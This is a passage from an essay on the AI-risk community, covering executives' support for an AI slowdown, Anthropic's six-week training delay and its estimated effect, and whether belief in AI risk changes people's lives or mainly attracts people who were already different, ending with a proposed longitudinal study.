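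Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and that Altman agreed to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese government dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The executives had helped persuade both governments that AI would decide which country led the world. Trump now gave that as a reason to keep going, while the Chinese government suspected a plot to hold China back.

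On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He considered six weeks a substantial concession because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

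Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length, partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and its competitors have not stopped. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading so soon after a listing means little, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster. The decision is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than of what one company can achieve alone. They gave up some of their lead because they expect danger, but refused to give up more because they also expect a race.

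### Changed or chosen?

Nearly all this evidence describes people after they came to believe, so it can't show how much the belief changed them. The community may also have attracted or selected people who were already like this. Yudkowsky was an ambitious teenager before he read Vinge, and a student who leaves Harvard for an AI company might otherwise have left to start a different company. Amodei recruits people who care about safety, and the fellowships choose applicants who already know the arguments.

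There is some evidence of real change. Hoes and Gilardi assigned their headlines at random, so the headlines must have caused the extra worry, although reading a headline is a much smaller step than giving up a career. Hofstadter came to expect what he had denied for decades. AI researchers as a group sharply shortened their timelines in the year before the 2023 survey, and they had not joined the field because they expected a singularity. But none of this shows how many people live differently because of a new belief.

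The missing comparison also affects how the movement judges its own programmes. EA Crux Project reports that 37 percent of the people who took one AI safety course in 2022 now work full-time in the field, and that programmes spend $5,000 to $40,000 for each career they change. Suppose this course spent $20,000 for each participant now in the field, or $7,400 per participant overall. If 30 of every 37 who entered the field would have done so anyway, the course changed only seven careers per hundred participants, at a cost of about $106,000 each.

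A better study would start before people believe. Researchers could survey several thousand first-year students in computing and other subjects about their timelines, savings, career plans and wish for children, and repeat the survey every year. If the belief changes people, their plans should shift after their timelines do, and shift back if the timelines lengthen. If the belief mostly attracts people who were already different, those who later adopt it should already have been unusual in their first year. Training programmes could run an even cleaner test. They turn away many applicants who are nearly as good as those they accept, so they could choose among the borderline ones by lot and compare how the accepted and rejected applicants are living five years later.
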